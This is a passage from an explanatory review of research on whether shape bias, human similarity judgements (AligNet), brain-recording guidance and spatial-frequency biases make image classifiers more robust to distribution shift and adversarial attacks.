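Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias was related only to accuracy on drawings and other renditions, and only moderately. A link is least surprising there, because drawings lack textures such as fur. Shape bias did not predict accuracy on corrupted photographs or under attack. Across all kinds of network, those with more shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs.

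Among adversarially trained networks, by contrast, accuracy rose with shape bias and then fell, and the best networks under PGD had a shape bias of about 0.5. A network with a nearly human shape bias could therefore be less robust than one halfway between shape and texture. However, shape bias in this group also varied with the size of the attacks used in training, and the most robust networks in the collection were all adversarially trained. The curve may reflect the strength of that training rather than an ideal mix of shape and texture.

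Reliance on coarse detail predicted robustness to attacks better than shape bias did. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered out fine detail from images and measured how much of its normal accuracy each network kept. Networks that kept more also tended to withstand PGD better, which makes sense because attacks on ImageNet models mostly alter fine detail. Reliance on coarse detail often accompanies shape bias, but they are separate properties. The network trained on restyled pictures had a shape bias of 0.81 but kept only 56% of its accuracy after the filtering, while an ordinary network with a shape bias of 0.21 kept 63%.

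This suggests another explanation for the developmental diet's results. Its early blur and contrast threshold both discourage a network from depending on fine detail, so part of the protection against very small attacks may come from that rather than from shape. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* finds that removing fine detail in itself makes models behave more like people. Human-like behaviour and resistance to small attacks could therefore have a common cause without one producing the other.

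Fine detail can still help networks recognise images. Networks that could classify some pictures from fine detail alone did better on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and drawings, but worse under attack. Even the network best at this recognised only 9% of such pictures on average, and a person would see little in them but noise. Making a network ignore everything that people ignore could therefore improve its resistance to attacks but reduce its accuracy on some new images, so making networks more like humans may not improve every kind of robustness.

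Gavrikov and Keuper draw only limited conclusions from these results, which are correlations. The adversarially trained networks also share almost all their other training settings. The study looked for a single property that would predict every sort of generalisation, and a property that fails this test might still help with one sort, or in combination with others. The diet-trained networks came later and were not in the collection. One of them, the accuracy-favouring version, departs from the collection's clearest pattern because it gained both shape bias and accuracy, although on ecoset and not on ImageNet. The 48 networks therefore show that a high shape bias, by itself, is a poor reason to expect robustness, but not that every method of teaching shape will fail.

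### Outlines without texture

Part of the problem may be the score itself. Shape bias ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a network can score well while failing to recognise most of the shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), published in *PLOS ONE*, tested five leading networks on objects with conflicting textures. The networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a shape bias of about 56% even though they missed the shape in nearly two-thirds of trials. People identified the shape in 87% of trials. The experimenters had told them whether to name the shape or the texture, but the gap is too large for this advantage to explain all of it.

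Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained on restyled pictures. They used 6,874 images in which parts of a scene, such as market stalls or trees in a forest, form the outline of another object, such as a bicycle or a panda. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of the hidden shapes. A network trained on restyled pictures identified 14.3%, despite its high shape bias, and mostly grouped the images by scene. A network trained on the shape-favouring version of the developmental diet identified 36.2%, more than any other model they tested, including GPT-4o at 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.2%. It evidently learned something about overall shape that networks do not learn from restyled pictures, although it still missed almost two-thirds of the shapes.

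Kato, He and colleagues ran a broader test, published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, some became patches of texture with no outline, and some were filled with many small objects, which preserved the internal details but destroyed the usual outline. Whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks did worse than people, and no network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions.

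Networks trained on both images and text matched people more closely on average, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue available. As with the corruption benchmarks, a closer average match did not mean that the networks used shape as people do.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most of the networks could not. The networks' answers for cats and butterflies included crossword puzzle, window screen, chain mail and nematode, according to the dpa-AFX report. These pictures are a distribution shift, not an adversarial attack, because the researchers used the same pattern for every network and did not search for the one that would cause the most errors. An attacker who could choose the pattern for each network would cause at least as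 many errors as the crosses did.

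## Does training on human similarity judgements help when the data shift?

A network that follows outlines well can still represent unrelated objects as similar. In one vision transformer, a common type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches, the features for lizards lay close to those for some plants and fruits. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute this to similar textures, colours or backgrounds. When they fine-tuned such models on human-like similarity judgements, training them further from their existing weights, the features for lizards moved towards those for other animals. A model that has learned what animals have in common should cope better with an unfamiliar one, so there is good reason to expect a benefit under distribution shift, but less reason to expect one under attack, because people judged only unaltered pictures.

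### From odd-one-out choices to training data

The method, AligNet, appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. It was a joint project of Google DeepMind and several German institutes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us*. The human data come from THINGS, a collection of object photographs. In the odd-one-out task, 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices about only 1,854 pictures, one for each kind of object. People disagree so often that even an ideal model could match only about 67% of individual choices, while guessing would match 33%.

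A model does the task by computing a similarity $S$ for each of the three pairs from its features. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. For pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that the model picks $a$ and $b$ as the closest pair is

$$q_{ab} = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose a model gives the fox and the cat a similarity of 3, and gives each of them a similarity of 1 to the starfish. It then picks the starfish as the odd one out with a probability of about 79%.

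Muttenthaler and colleagues first made a teacher from SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on paired images and text. They froze its weights and fitted a transformation of its features, $x' = Wx + b$, to the human choices. A penalty kept $W$ close to a plain rescaling, so most images kept their near neighbours. A single choice doesn't show how hard the decision was, so they used a statistical model to estimate how people's choices would split on each triplet, and fitted the teacher to those probabilities. Its agreement with human choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

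Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher to create the training data. They grouped ImageNet's training pictures into clusters using the teacher's transformed features and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, they recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible pairs.

In the last step, several smaller models, the students, learned to reproduce these probabilities. If $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the loss for one triplet is

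$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

The loss is zero when the teacher and student agree. If the teacher gives the fox and the cat 79%, while the student gives them 20% and gives the fox and the starfish 60%, the loss is about 0.83. A second penalty kept the student's weights near their starting values.

The teacher was necessary because students fine-tuned directly on the THINGS choices overfitted to the small set of pictures. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned students this way, accuracy on ImageNet with one labelled example per category fell below that of the original model in almost every setting they tried. Google DeepMind (2025) credits the diversity of the generated data with removing this overfitting.

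Fitting even a simple transformation to human similarity judgements can harm a model. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) fitted one to people's choices in the THINGS dataset without protecting the model's existing structure. Only 12.2% of ImageNet pictures kept their nearest neighbour, and the model became worse at learning from a few examples. A version that protected local structure kept 76.3% of the nearest neighbours and improved few-shot learning. The THINGS choices mostly reflect broad categories, so a model can match them while losing the finer distinctions that a classifier needs.

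### New breeds of a familiar animal

The most direct test of distribution shift was BREEDS, a group of four benchmarks that combine ImageNet categories into broader classes. Each class has different subgroups in training and testing. For example, the training pictures of dogs might show Dalmatians and schnauzers, while the test pictures show poodles and German shepherds. Entity-13 has 13 broad classes with 20 subgroups each, Entity-30 has 30 with eight each, and the other two benchmarks cover living things and objects.

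Muttenthaler and colleagues held each model's features fixed, trained a linear classifier on some subgroups and tested it on the others. AligNet fine-tuning improved accuracy for every type of model on all four benchmarks, and the initially weakest models gained most. This fits the lizard example. If fine-tuning brings the features of all dogs closer together, a classifier trained to separate Dalmatians from cats is more likely to classify poodles correctly too.

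However, the shift is milder than it sounds, because the AligNet triplets came from the whole ImageNet training set. With 10 million triplets, each picture appeared about 23 times on average. Fine-tuning therefore exposed the students to many poodle pictures and to the teacher's estimates of how closely poodles resemble other dogs. Only the linear classifier on top of the features was trained without poodles. Models first trained on ImageNet had already been trained on these breeds, so comparing them before and after fine-tuning is fair, but it doesn't show how they would handle an animal missing from all their training. For models first trained on other data, some of the gain could come simply from the extra training on ImageNet pictures.

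Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that BREEDS is also closely related to the benefits of AligNet. They trained one network on the triplets alone, starting from random weights. It matched the other fine-tuned students on Entity-13 and Entity-30, but did far worse on altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. Success on BREEDS is good evidence about new subgroups of known classes, but weaker evidence about other shifts.

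### Photographs that models get wrong

On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, fine-tuning improved accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. The largest gain was for CapPa, a model originally trained to write captions. Its accuracy rose 1.6-fold, which implies a change from roughly 16% to 25%.

The paper's supplement adds tests on other versions of ImageNet. Across all models and test sets, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points. ImageNet-A raises that average, with a mean gain of 5.6 points. The gain was 1.8 points on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, 1.4 on the drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet-R, and 1.5 on a relabelled copy of the original test set. The relabelled copy has no new kinds of image, so gains of one or two points elsewhere may reflect better recognition in general rather than greater robustness.

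Stronger models gained less. The SigLIP models became slightly worse on corruptions and renditions. For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, the effect on these test sets was negligible or harmful. Muttenthaler and colleagues think that AligNet gives models clearer concepts but does not help when corruption or artistic style causes the error.

None of this involves an attack, and a new model can improve on ImageNet-A just by making different mistakes from earlier models. Neither the preprint nor its supplement reports a norm-bounded attack on any AligNet model, although the supplement does compare the method with adversarial training. That comparison measures accuracy on ImageNet and its variants, not robust accuracy. These are some of its results for one size of vision transformer:

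| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 11.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial | 73.4% | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary, then AligNet | 77.6% | 15.2% | 40.2% |

The first two rows come from an earlier survey, so the networks may differ in more than the fine-tuning. Even so, the adversarially trained network did worse on ImageNet-A than the ordinary one. A high score on ImageNet-A is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attacks.

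The same comparison lists 72.3% on ImageNet-C for the AligNet network and 34.3% for the ordinary one. This 38-point gap is hard to reconcile with the average gain of 1.8 points on that test set. The two differences were probably measured differently, and the 1.8-point figure is safer to rely on.

There are also reasons to doubt that AligNet would help much against small attacks. Its loss doesn't penalise sensitivity to faint pixel changes, and fine-tuning reorganised the later layers most. When Muttenthaler and colleagues checked the first five layers of several models against human judgements of small, distorted image patches, fine-tuning had changed agreement by less than two percentage points on every type of distortion. An attack has to pass through those early layers, which may well be as sensitive as they were before fine-tuning. This could be tested directly by running AutoAttack on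 the fine-tuned models, which are public.

### A teacher that learned nothing from people

AligNet's student model learns from human choices, but also from a much larger model and a deliberate selection of triplets. To see how much the human choices contributed, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same teacher but without fitting it to THINGS.

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared students of the aligned and unaligned teachers on one-shot classification, in which a linear classifier learns each category from a single labelled picture. The unaligned teacher's students showed most of the improvement over the original models. Human alignment added a small but statistically significant gain, with the aligned teacher's students doing better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers attribute the few-shot gains largely to the teacher and the method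 of passing on its judgements.

Students that learned from randomly chosen triplets had much lower one-shot accuracy than those that learned from triplets chosen using the clusters. Drawing two pictures from one ImageNet category and a third from another worked about as well as using the clusters.

The human data had a much larger effect on how human-like the students became. One vision transformer matched 34.9% of the human choices in THINGS before fine-tuning, 47.5% after learning from the unaligned teacher and 60.5% after learning from the aligned one. Separately, 49 people rated the similarity of the 200 pairs of pictures on which the two fine-tuned versions differed most. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the aligned version's and −0.12 with the unaligned version's. The human choices changed the features, but most of the benefit in one-shot learning did not depend on that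 change.

Muttenthaler and colleagues do not report this control for BREEDS, ImageNet-A or the other ImageNet variants, so it is unclear how much of those gains came from human judgements. A student might become more robust to new data simply by copying a stronger model. The weaker students gained more, which fits that explanation.

However, the teacher model itself improved on BREEDS after fine-tuning on AligNet data, and some students overtook it on Entity-30. Copying a stronger model cannot explain the teacher's gain, because it was its own teacher, and Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that the human data matter more on BREEDS. But fine-tuning also gave the teacher practice on ImageNet pictures and a useful selection of triplets. An unaligned teacher fine-tuned on its own judgements would have had both, so its score on BREEDS would show whether human judgements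 made the difference.

### Appearance, meaning and the choice of task

Another research group fine-tuned several leading models on human judgements about appearance rather than broad categories, then tested them on a wide range of tasks. The judgements came from NIGHTS, a collection of 20,000 triplets of synthetic images. For each triplet, people chose which of two images looked more like the third. The images in a triplet usually showed the same sort of thing but differed in pose, layout, colour or number of objects.

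The models improved at tasks that depend on such properties. They counted objects more accurately in 35 of 36 comparisons. They also became better at finding a shop's picture of a garment from a customer's photograph, which is some evidence of robustness to a practical shift, because lighting, pose and background all change. DINO, a model trained on unlabelled images, put a correct match first in 11.7% of searches, up from 8.0%.

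Ordinary classification usually got worse after training on human similarity judgements. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, the accuracy of DINOv2, DINO's successor, fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, and OpenCLIP's fell from 90.4% to 83.7%. The group suggests that pictures in such fine-grained tasks can look alike but belong to different categories. A model that learns to place similar-looking dogs together may be worse at telling their breeds apart.

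The group also tested a shift in data directly by training a simple depth estimator on one set of scenes and applying it to another. With DINO's features, human alignment improved all six measures of accuracy. With DINOv2's features, it improved three and worsened the other three, including the main measure of error. The benefit varied between models as well as between tasks.

The type of judgement mattered too. When the group repeated the fine-tuning with the same number of triplets from other sources, judgements from THINGS made counting and garment retrieval worse overall, while judgements about blur, compression and other distortions had little effect. The amount of training also affected the results. Retrieval improved quickly at first, then declined after about 1,000 steps, but stayed above its starting level.

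The harm from THINGS in these tests is consistent with the gains from AligNet, because the group fine-tuned models directly on the THINGS choices, which Muttenthaler and colleagues also found harmful. The results suggest that similarity judgements help when they capture distinctions the task needs and when training preserves what the model has already learned.

### Alignment across 491 existing models

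Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) evaluated existing models instead of training new ones. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, they compared 491 models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Their theory predicts that either very high or very low alignment with humans helps a model learn from few examples.

The theory treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as whether it is closer to a dog than to a chair. Each answer is worth one bit of information if the student has the same sense of similarity. If they disagree on a random fraction $\epsilon$ of such questions, an answer is worth only

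$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits. At 10% disagreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. At 40% it needs about 34 times as many. At 90% the figure is back to 1.9, because a student that is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer.

The models roughly followed this pattern on shifted data too. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models averaged 59.9% on ImageNet-A, the five least aligned 30.9%, and the five closest to average alignment 10.3%. On black-and-white sketches, the same three groups averaged 48.1%, 38.1% and 26.9%. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for robustness but not necessary, and that a partial increase in alignment could even do harm.

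Those groups of five also differ in other ways, such as size, design and training data. The relationship is weaker across all 491 models. After controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths correlated accuracy on shifted images with how far a model's alignment was from the average, in either direction. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNet-A, 0.17 for renditions and 0.19 for sketches. This distance therefore explains about 3% to 6% of the variation that ordinary accuracy leaves unexplained. Ordinary accuracy correlates with the scores on shifted images at 0.81 to 0.86, so it predicts them far better.

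How well alignment predicted few-shot learning also depended on the images. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured alignment on natural photographs, and the link was strongest on similar photographs, weaker on greyscale pictures of clothing and weakest on handwritten digits. A high alignment score may therefore be least informative about the most unfamiliar images.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths also say that alignment lowers susceptibility to adversarial attacks, but their evidence is results on ImageNet-A and a theorem. The theorem defines an adversarial example as any image on which a model's similarity judgements differ most from a person's, however far that image is from an ordinary photograph. The proof treats candidate images as random draws, so a model whose judgements are closer to a person's on average also tends to be closer in the worst case. Attackers do not choose images at random,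 so the proof does not apply to gradient-based attacks.

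## Does training on brain recordings protect against attacks?

Muttenthaler and colleagues reported no norm-bounded attacks on their models, but researchers who train networks on brain recordings usually test theirs against such attacks. The recordings add a second target to the loss, alongside the labels. Many different sets of weights would label the training pictures equally well, and the second target steers training towards those that also fit the recordings.

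Early studies used recordings from animal brains. *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (Li et al., 2019) used mouse visual cortex, and *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani et al., 2021) used monkey V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Dapello et al. (2022) used monkey IT cortex, at the other end of the visual pathway, and reported better adversarial robustness and closer agreement with human behaviour. Guo et al. (2024) co-trained object recognition models with human EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and found limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness.

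These studies differ so much that it is hard to tell whether the choice of brain region matters. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, changed only the region the recordings came from and kept the network and the person the same. They call their method neural guidance.

### From one person's brain scans to a training signal

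The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which volunteers viewed thousands of everyday photographs in an fMRI scanner. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. These changes are a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. Shao and colleagues based their main results on the volunteer with the cleanest data, who had viewed 9,841 different pictures, most of them three times. Averaging the repeats reduced the noise.

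That is too few pictures to train a good classifier, and the volunteer had not viewed the ImageNet photographs that Shao and colleagues wanted to use. For each brain region, they therefore trained a network to predict the region's response to any picture. They fitted these networks to 8,859 of the scanned pictures and tested them on the other 982. A predicted V1 response is a list of 1,084 numbers.

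The seven regions run from the back of the brain forwards. V1 and V2 process edges and other local details, and V4 is an intermediate stage. Of the later regions, the ventral-occipital region (VO) responds most strongly to objects, the parahippocampal region (PHC) responds most strongly to scenes, and the lateral-occipital region (LO) processes whole shapes. The temporal-occipital region (TO) lies in front of LO.

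The guided network is a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues trained it on 50 ImageNet categories that resemble the contents of the scanned pictures. Its features feed two outputs, one that labels the picture and one that tries to match the predicted brain response. For each picture $x$ with label $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{label}}(x, y) + \alpha\,\big\|\,n(x) - g(x)\,\big\|_2^2$$

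Here $n(x)$ is the network's estimate of the brain response, $g(x)$ is the predictor's estimate, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the match between them. Shao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to balance the two tasks. They removed the brain output before testing, so the attacks, all of them unseen, targeted an ordinary classifier.

### Later brain regions help more

Any second task might make a network more robust, so Shao and colleagues trained four comparison networks to check this. One learned only to label pictures. Another had to match the outputs of a predictor with random weights. The other two had to match genuine V1 or TO predictions, but for the wrong pictures.

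All four were about equally vulnerable to PGD, and all seven guided networks were less vulnerable. V1 and V2 guidance gave similar gains. The gains were larger with V4 guidance, larger still with LO, VO and PHC, and largest with TO. In their 2026 follow-up, Shao and colleagues show five training runs for each network, which varied very little.

The mismatched pictures are the most informative control. They gave the network brain-like targets with realistic statistics, but the benefit disappeared, so the benefit must depend on information in the responses about each picture. The controls do not show that this information has to come from a brain, because none of the four networks learned from another kind of meaningful target, such as the late-layer features of a different trained network. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran a similar control with their unaligned teacher, and most of the one-shot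 gain remained. Later brain regions carry more information about object categories than V1 does, and an artificial target with the same information might work just as well.

Even guidance from V1 helped noticeably, but fMRI is too slow to show whether the useful information was in V1 from the start or came back to it from later regions.

TO's first place is less certain than the general trend. The region is better known for responding to motion than for recognising objects, although it may contribute to the perception of three-dimensional shape. Its recordings were also the cleanest, with the pictures accounting for about 43% of the variance in its voxels on average, compared with 29% to 32% in the other regions. TO guidance may therefore have worked best partly because its predictor had better data. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more volunteers, the exact order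 varied, but later regions still helped more than early ones, even where the recordings from V1 and V2 were cleaner.

### How large is the gain?

The main results of the 2024 study by Shao and colleagues are ratios of each network's accuracy under attack to its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose one network scores 80% on unaltered pictures and 40% under attack, while another scores 60% and 33%. The second has the better ratio, 0.55 against 0.50, but it classifies fewer attacked pictures correctly. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether guidance reduced a network's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

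The paper's text gives no absolute robust accuracies. In slides for a 2024 workshop talk, *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues put the largest gain at 22%, but they don't say at which attack budget or whether they mean the ratio of robust to ordinary accuracy. For a network with 80% ordinary accuracy, a rise of 0.22 in that ratio would add nearly 18 percentage points to robust accuracy, while a 22% relative improvement on a robust accuracy of 20% would add about four.

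At an attack budget of $\varepsilon = 0.015$, or 3.8/255, PGD made the unguided network classify a llama as a Komodo lizard with 99.63% confidence. The comparison between volunteers averaged results at budgets of 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011, or about 1.8/255 to 2.8/255. The 2026 follow-up used budgets from 1/255 to 7/255, and Shao and colleagues describe the difference between guided and control networks as prominent at 4/255. That budget is far above the PGD budgets in Lu and colleagues' tests of the developmental diet, so the evidence for brain-trained networks is considerably stronger.

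It is unknown whether neural guidance protects nearly as well as adversarial training. The 2024 study compared 16 networks, none of them adversarially trained. Published scores for adversarially trained ImageNet networks are not comparable, because they usually involve 1,000 categories, and the study's 50 categories give an attacker fewer wrong labels to aim for. A fair comparison would require adversarially training the same ResNet-18 on the same 50 categories and reporting both methods' accuracy on unattacked images.

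### Five attacks, mostly of one kind

The order of the regions held under four further attacks, which makes the result look broader than it is:

| Attack | Measure of size | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | ℓ∞ | Many steps along the gradient's signs |
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | One such step |
| AutoAttack | ℓ∞ | Three gradient-based attacks and one that only queries the model |
| FGM | ℓ2 | One step along the gradient itself |
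| DeepFool | ℓ2 | Repeated steps towards the nearest change of label |

FGSM and FGM are single-step relatives of PGD, so success against them adds little evidence that robustness generalises. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, but it also follows gradients. The two ℓ2 attacks allow some changes that the ℓ∞ attacks forbid, but all five attacks make small changes to pixel values.

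Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, is the one real exception. AutoAttack counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. If neural guidance had only hidden the gradients, Square Attack should have removed much of the advantage. The AutoAttack result is therefore the best evidence in the study that the gain is not just gradient masking. However, Square Attack is weaker than a good gradient attack and doesn't rule masking out.

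Shao and colleagues also found the same order of regions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 categories. The gains were smaller, which they suggest may be due to the low resolution. They adapted the predictors to small pictures and trained new guided networks on CIFAR-100 itself, so the result shows that the method works on a second dataset. It doesn't test how a trained network copes with new data.

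The captioning experiment comes closer to testing generalisation. Shao and colleagues froze the features of their ImageNet-trained networks and trained a separate network to write captions from them. The pictures came from the set the volunteer had viewed in the scanner, not from ImageNet. Under PGD, the captions followed the same order, with features from networks guided by later brain regions proving more robust. The protection evidently comes partly from the features, not just from the final layer that assigns labels. But the predictors had learned from the same collection of pictures, so the subject matter was largely familiar, and the study did not test corruptions or unusual photographs.

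### Smoothness without shape

Guidance also made the networks smoother, which means that their loss changes less steeply as a picture changes. Shao and colleagues measured the steepest slope they could find near each picture:

$$\max_{\|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L(\theta, \hat{x}, y)\big\|_2$$

Where the loss slopes gently, a small change to the input can raise it only a little. The guided networks had a smoother loss than the comparison networks at every distance tested. Guidance from later brain regions produced more smoothness, except that V2 guidance produced slightly less than V1 guidance.

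Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, also smooths a network and is much cheaper than brain scanning. Shao and colleagues trained five networks with different amounts of weight decay to cover about the same range of smoothness as the brain-guided networks. More weight decay also made a network more robust to PGD, so at least some protection is available without brain recordings.

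But guidance also changed what the networks relied on in a way that smoothing alone did not. When shape and texture conflicted, the comparison networks mostly followed texture. Networks guided by later regions moved steadily towards shape, while those with heavy weight decay moved less, even when they were just as smooth. The shape bias may not be what protects the networks, though. Gavrikov and Keuper found no link between shape bias and robustness to attack among their networks without adversarial training, and weight decay improved robustness with little increase in shape bias.

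The two methods also differed under transferred attacks, in which Shao and colleagues made adversarial images for the unguided network and tested the other networks on them. At similar levels of smoothness, guided networks classified more of these images correctly than weight-decay networks did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that guidance produces a different arrangement of features. A direct comparison supports this interpretation, because the guided networks' features differed from those of the comparison and weight-decay networks, which mostly resembled one another.

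Transferred attacks give an unusual network an advantage, because images designed to fool ordinary networks will miss some of its weaknesses. An attacker who designed the images on their own brain-guided network would probably do better. The study compares networks at matched smoothness only on transferred attacks, so it doesn't show whether brain guidance protects better than weight decay when the attacker targets each network directly.

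### The human channel

Guided networks might be more robust because they depend less on fine detail. Gavrikov and Keuper's results suggest this, and *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images* (Li and colleagues, 2023) links the robustness of brain-trained networks to their reliance on coarse detail.

Experiments on people suggest a different explanation. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats, or cycles, across a picture. Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, corrupted pictures with noise at different frequencies. The noise badly impaired people's recognition only within a narrow middle band, called the human channel, and had little effect outside it, even at low frequencies. Shao and colleagues place the band at 28 to 56 cycles per image,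 or waves four to eight pixels long in a picture 224 pixels wide. Ordinary networks use a wider and more variable range, and those that concentrated more on the human channel tended to be more robust.

Earlier experiments could not separate the two explanations because they typically used blur to favour coarse detail. Blur has no sharp cutoff, so part of the human channel stayed visible.

In the 2026 follow-up, Shao and colleagues used attacks to find which frequencies each network relied on, since an attack of limited size concentrates its changes where the network is most sensitive. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255, kept the changes that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and measured how much of each change's power lay in each frequency band. They then ranked the seven guided networks and three controls by how far their use of a band differed from the unguided network's,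 and compared that ranking with their ranking by robustness.

For the human channel, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image and −0.81 for the finest detail, from 56 to 112 cycles, so the more robust networks relied less on the finest detail. The correlation was also negative, at −0.67, between 7 and 14 cycles, so robustness did not simply increase with reliance on coarser detail. Attacks with other budgets, an ℓ2 version of PGD, and FGSM all gave very similar frequency profiles.

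The correlation of 0.98 comes from only ten closely related networks. Any other property that increases from V1 guidance to TO guidance would also correlate with robustness, as shape bias and smoothness both do.

### Training a network towards a frequency band

Shao and colleagues therefore tried to produce the frequency preferences directly, without brain data. Each wave in a picture has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Randomising the phases destroys the visible structure at those frequencies but keeps the same amount of contrast. The new phase of each wave is

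$$\phi' = \angle\big(M e^{i\phi} + (1 - M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the original phase, $\phi_r$ is a random one and $\angle$ gives the angle of a complex number. The mask $M$ is 1 at frequencies the network should learn to use and 0 at those it should learn to ignore. In most conditions, the researchers treated 30% of the training pictures for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one. They trained five networks for each condition, from scratch, and attacked them with PGD at all seven budgets.

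Networks trained to rely more on the human channel did so, but they were less robust than ordinarily trained networks, and a stronger bias towards the channel reduced robustness further. Training that favoured both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness, even though it brought the networks' frequency profile closer to that of the guided networks.

A bias towards low frequencies alone had no effect or helped slightly. In another test, Shao and colleagues scrambled only one frequency band of the picture. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but by less than scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. The channel seems useful to networks, but it is not especially important to their robustness.

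These experiments show that a preference for the human channel is not enough to produce the gain. They are weaker evidence about whether the preference contributes to the gain in a guided network. Phase scrambling forces a network to learn from pictures full of meaningless structure, which may harm it in other ways. It also encourages attention to a band without indicating which information in the band to use. Shao and colleagues similarly suggest, about their own results, that the features the brain uses happen to lie mostly in certain bands. A network that learns those features would then rely on those bands too, but a network that learns to favour the bands may pick up different features.

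The networks' features fit this suggestion. Shao and colleagues compared how the networks and the volunteer's brain grouped 1,000 pictures, and found that the frequency-trained networks were generally no more brain-like than ordinary ones. A strong low-frequency bias made them slightly more similar to V1 and V4, but neural guidance increased the similarity far more.

To allow a direct comparison with the guided networks, Shao and colleagues trained two more low-frequency networks, also starting from pretrained weights. The one trained on pictures that kept only the lowest frequencies intact did not beat any of the guided networks. The other, trained with a mixture of masks based on different amounts of blur, matched the LO-guided network. In the 2024 study, LO guidance had given more protection than V1, V2 or V4 guidance. Changing the training pictures, without using brain data, could therefore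 give as much protection as some of the brain recordings.

The researchers emphasise that training on scrambled pictures was inefficient. It shifted networks towards low frequencies by up to four times as much as brain guidance did, so low frequencies can't be the main reason why guidance works. This argument about the mechanism is sound, but for someone who only wants a more robust network, scrambled pictures are much easier to obtain than brain scans, and only guidance from the best brain regions still has an advantage over them.

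The method of imposing the bias also matters. When Shao and colleagues filtered out the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them, robustness did not improve. They suggest that filtering removes fine detail from some pictures but does nothing to reduce the network's reliance on it in the others. A conference abstract on the same project, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases*, reports no gain from any frequency bias, but it describes filtering and a noise-based method, and the full paper is the better source.

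Networks trained partly on filtered pictures had no advantage at attack budgets of 1/255 and above. Lu and colleagues' PGD tests of the developmental diet stayed below that, so the filtering result is another reason to test the diet at larger budgets. It doesn't show that the diet would fail there, because the diet differs from that training in several ways, including its schedule and contrast threshold.

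Building the preference into the network's structure might work better than training the network to learn it. Li and colleagues (2023) improved robustness by putting a fixed blurring layer in front of a network, and *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex* similarly uses a fixed model of V1. Shao and colleagues warn that such layers also alter the gradients an attacker uses, which makes it hard to tell whether the network's vision has improved or the network is just harder to attack using gradients.

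### Compact categories and fragile teachers

Shao, Ma and colleagues favour a geometric explanation, which they developed in the 2025 revision of their first study, retitled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*. Each picture corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the responses of a brain region or a network layer. Pictures of dogs form one cloud of points and pictures of cars another. If the clouds are compact and a flat boundary separates them easily, a small shift in a dog picture's point is less likely to take it across the boundary.

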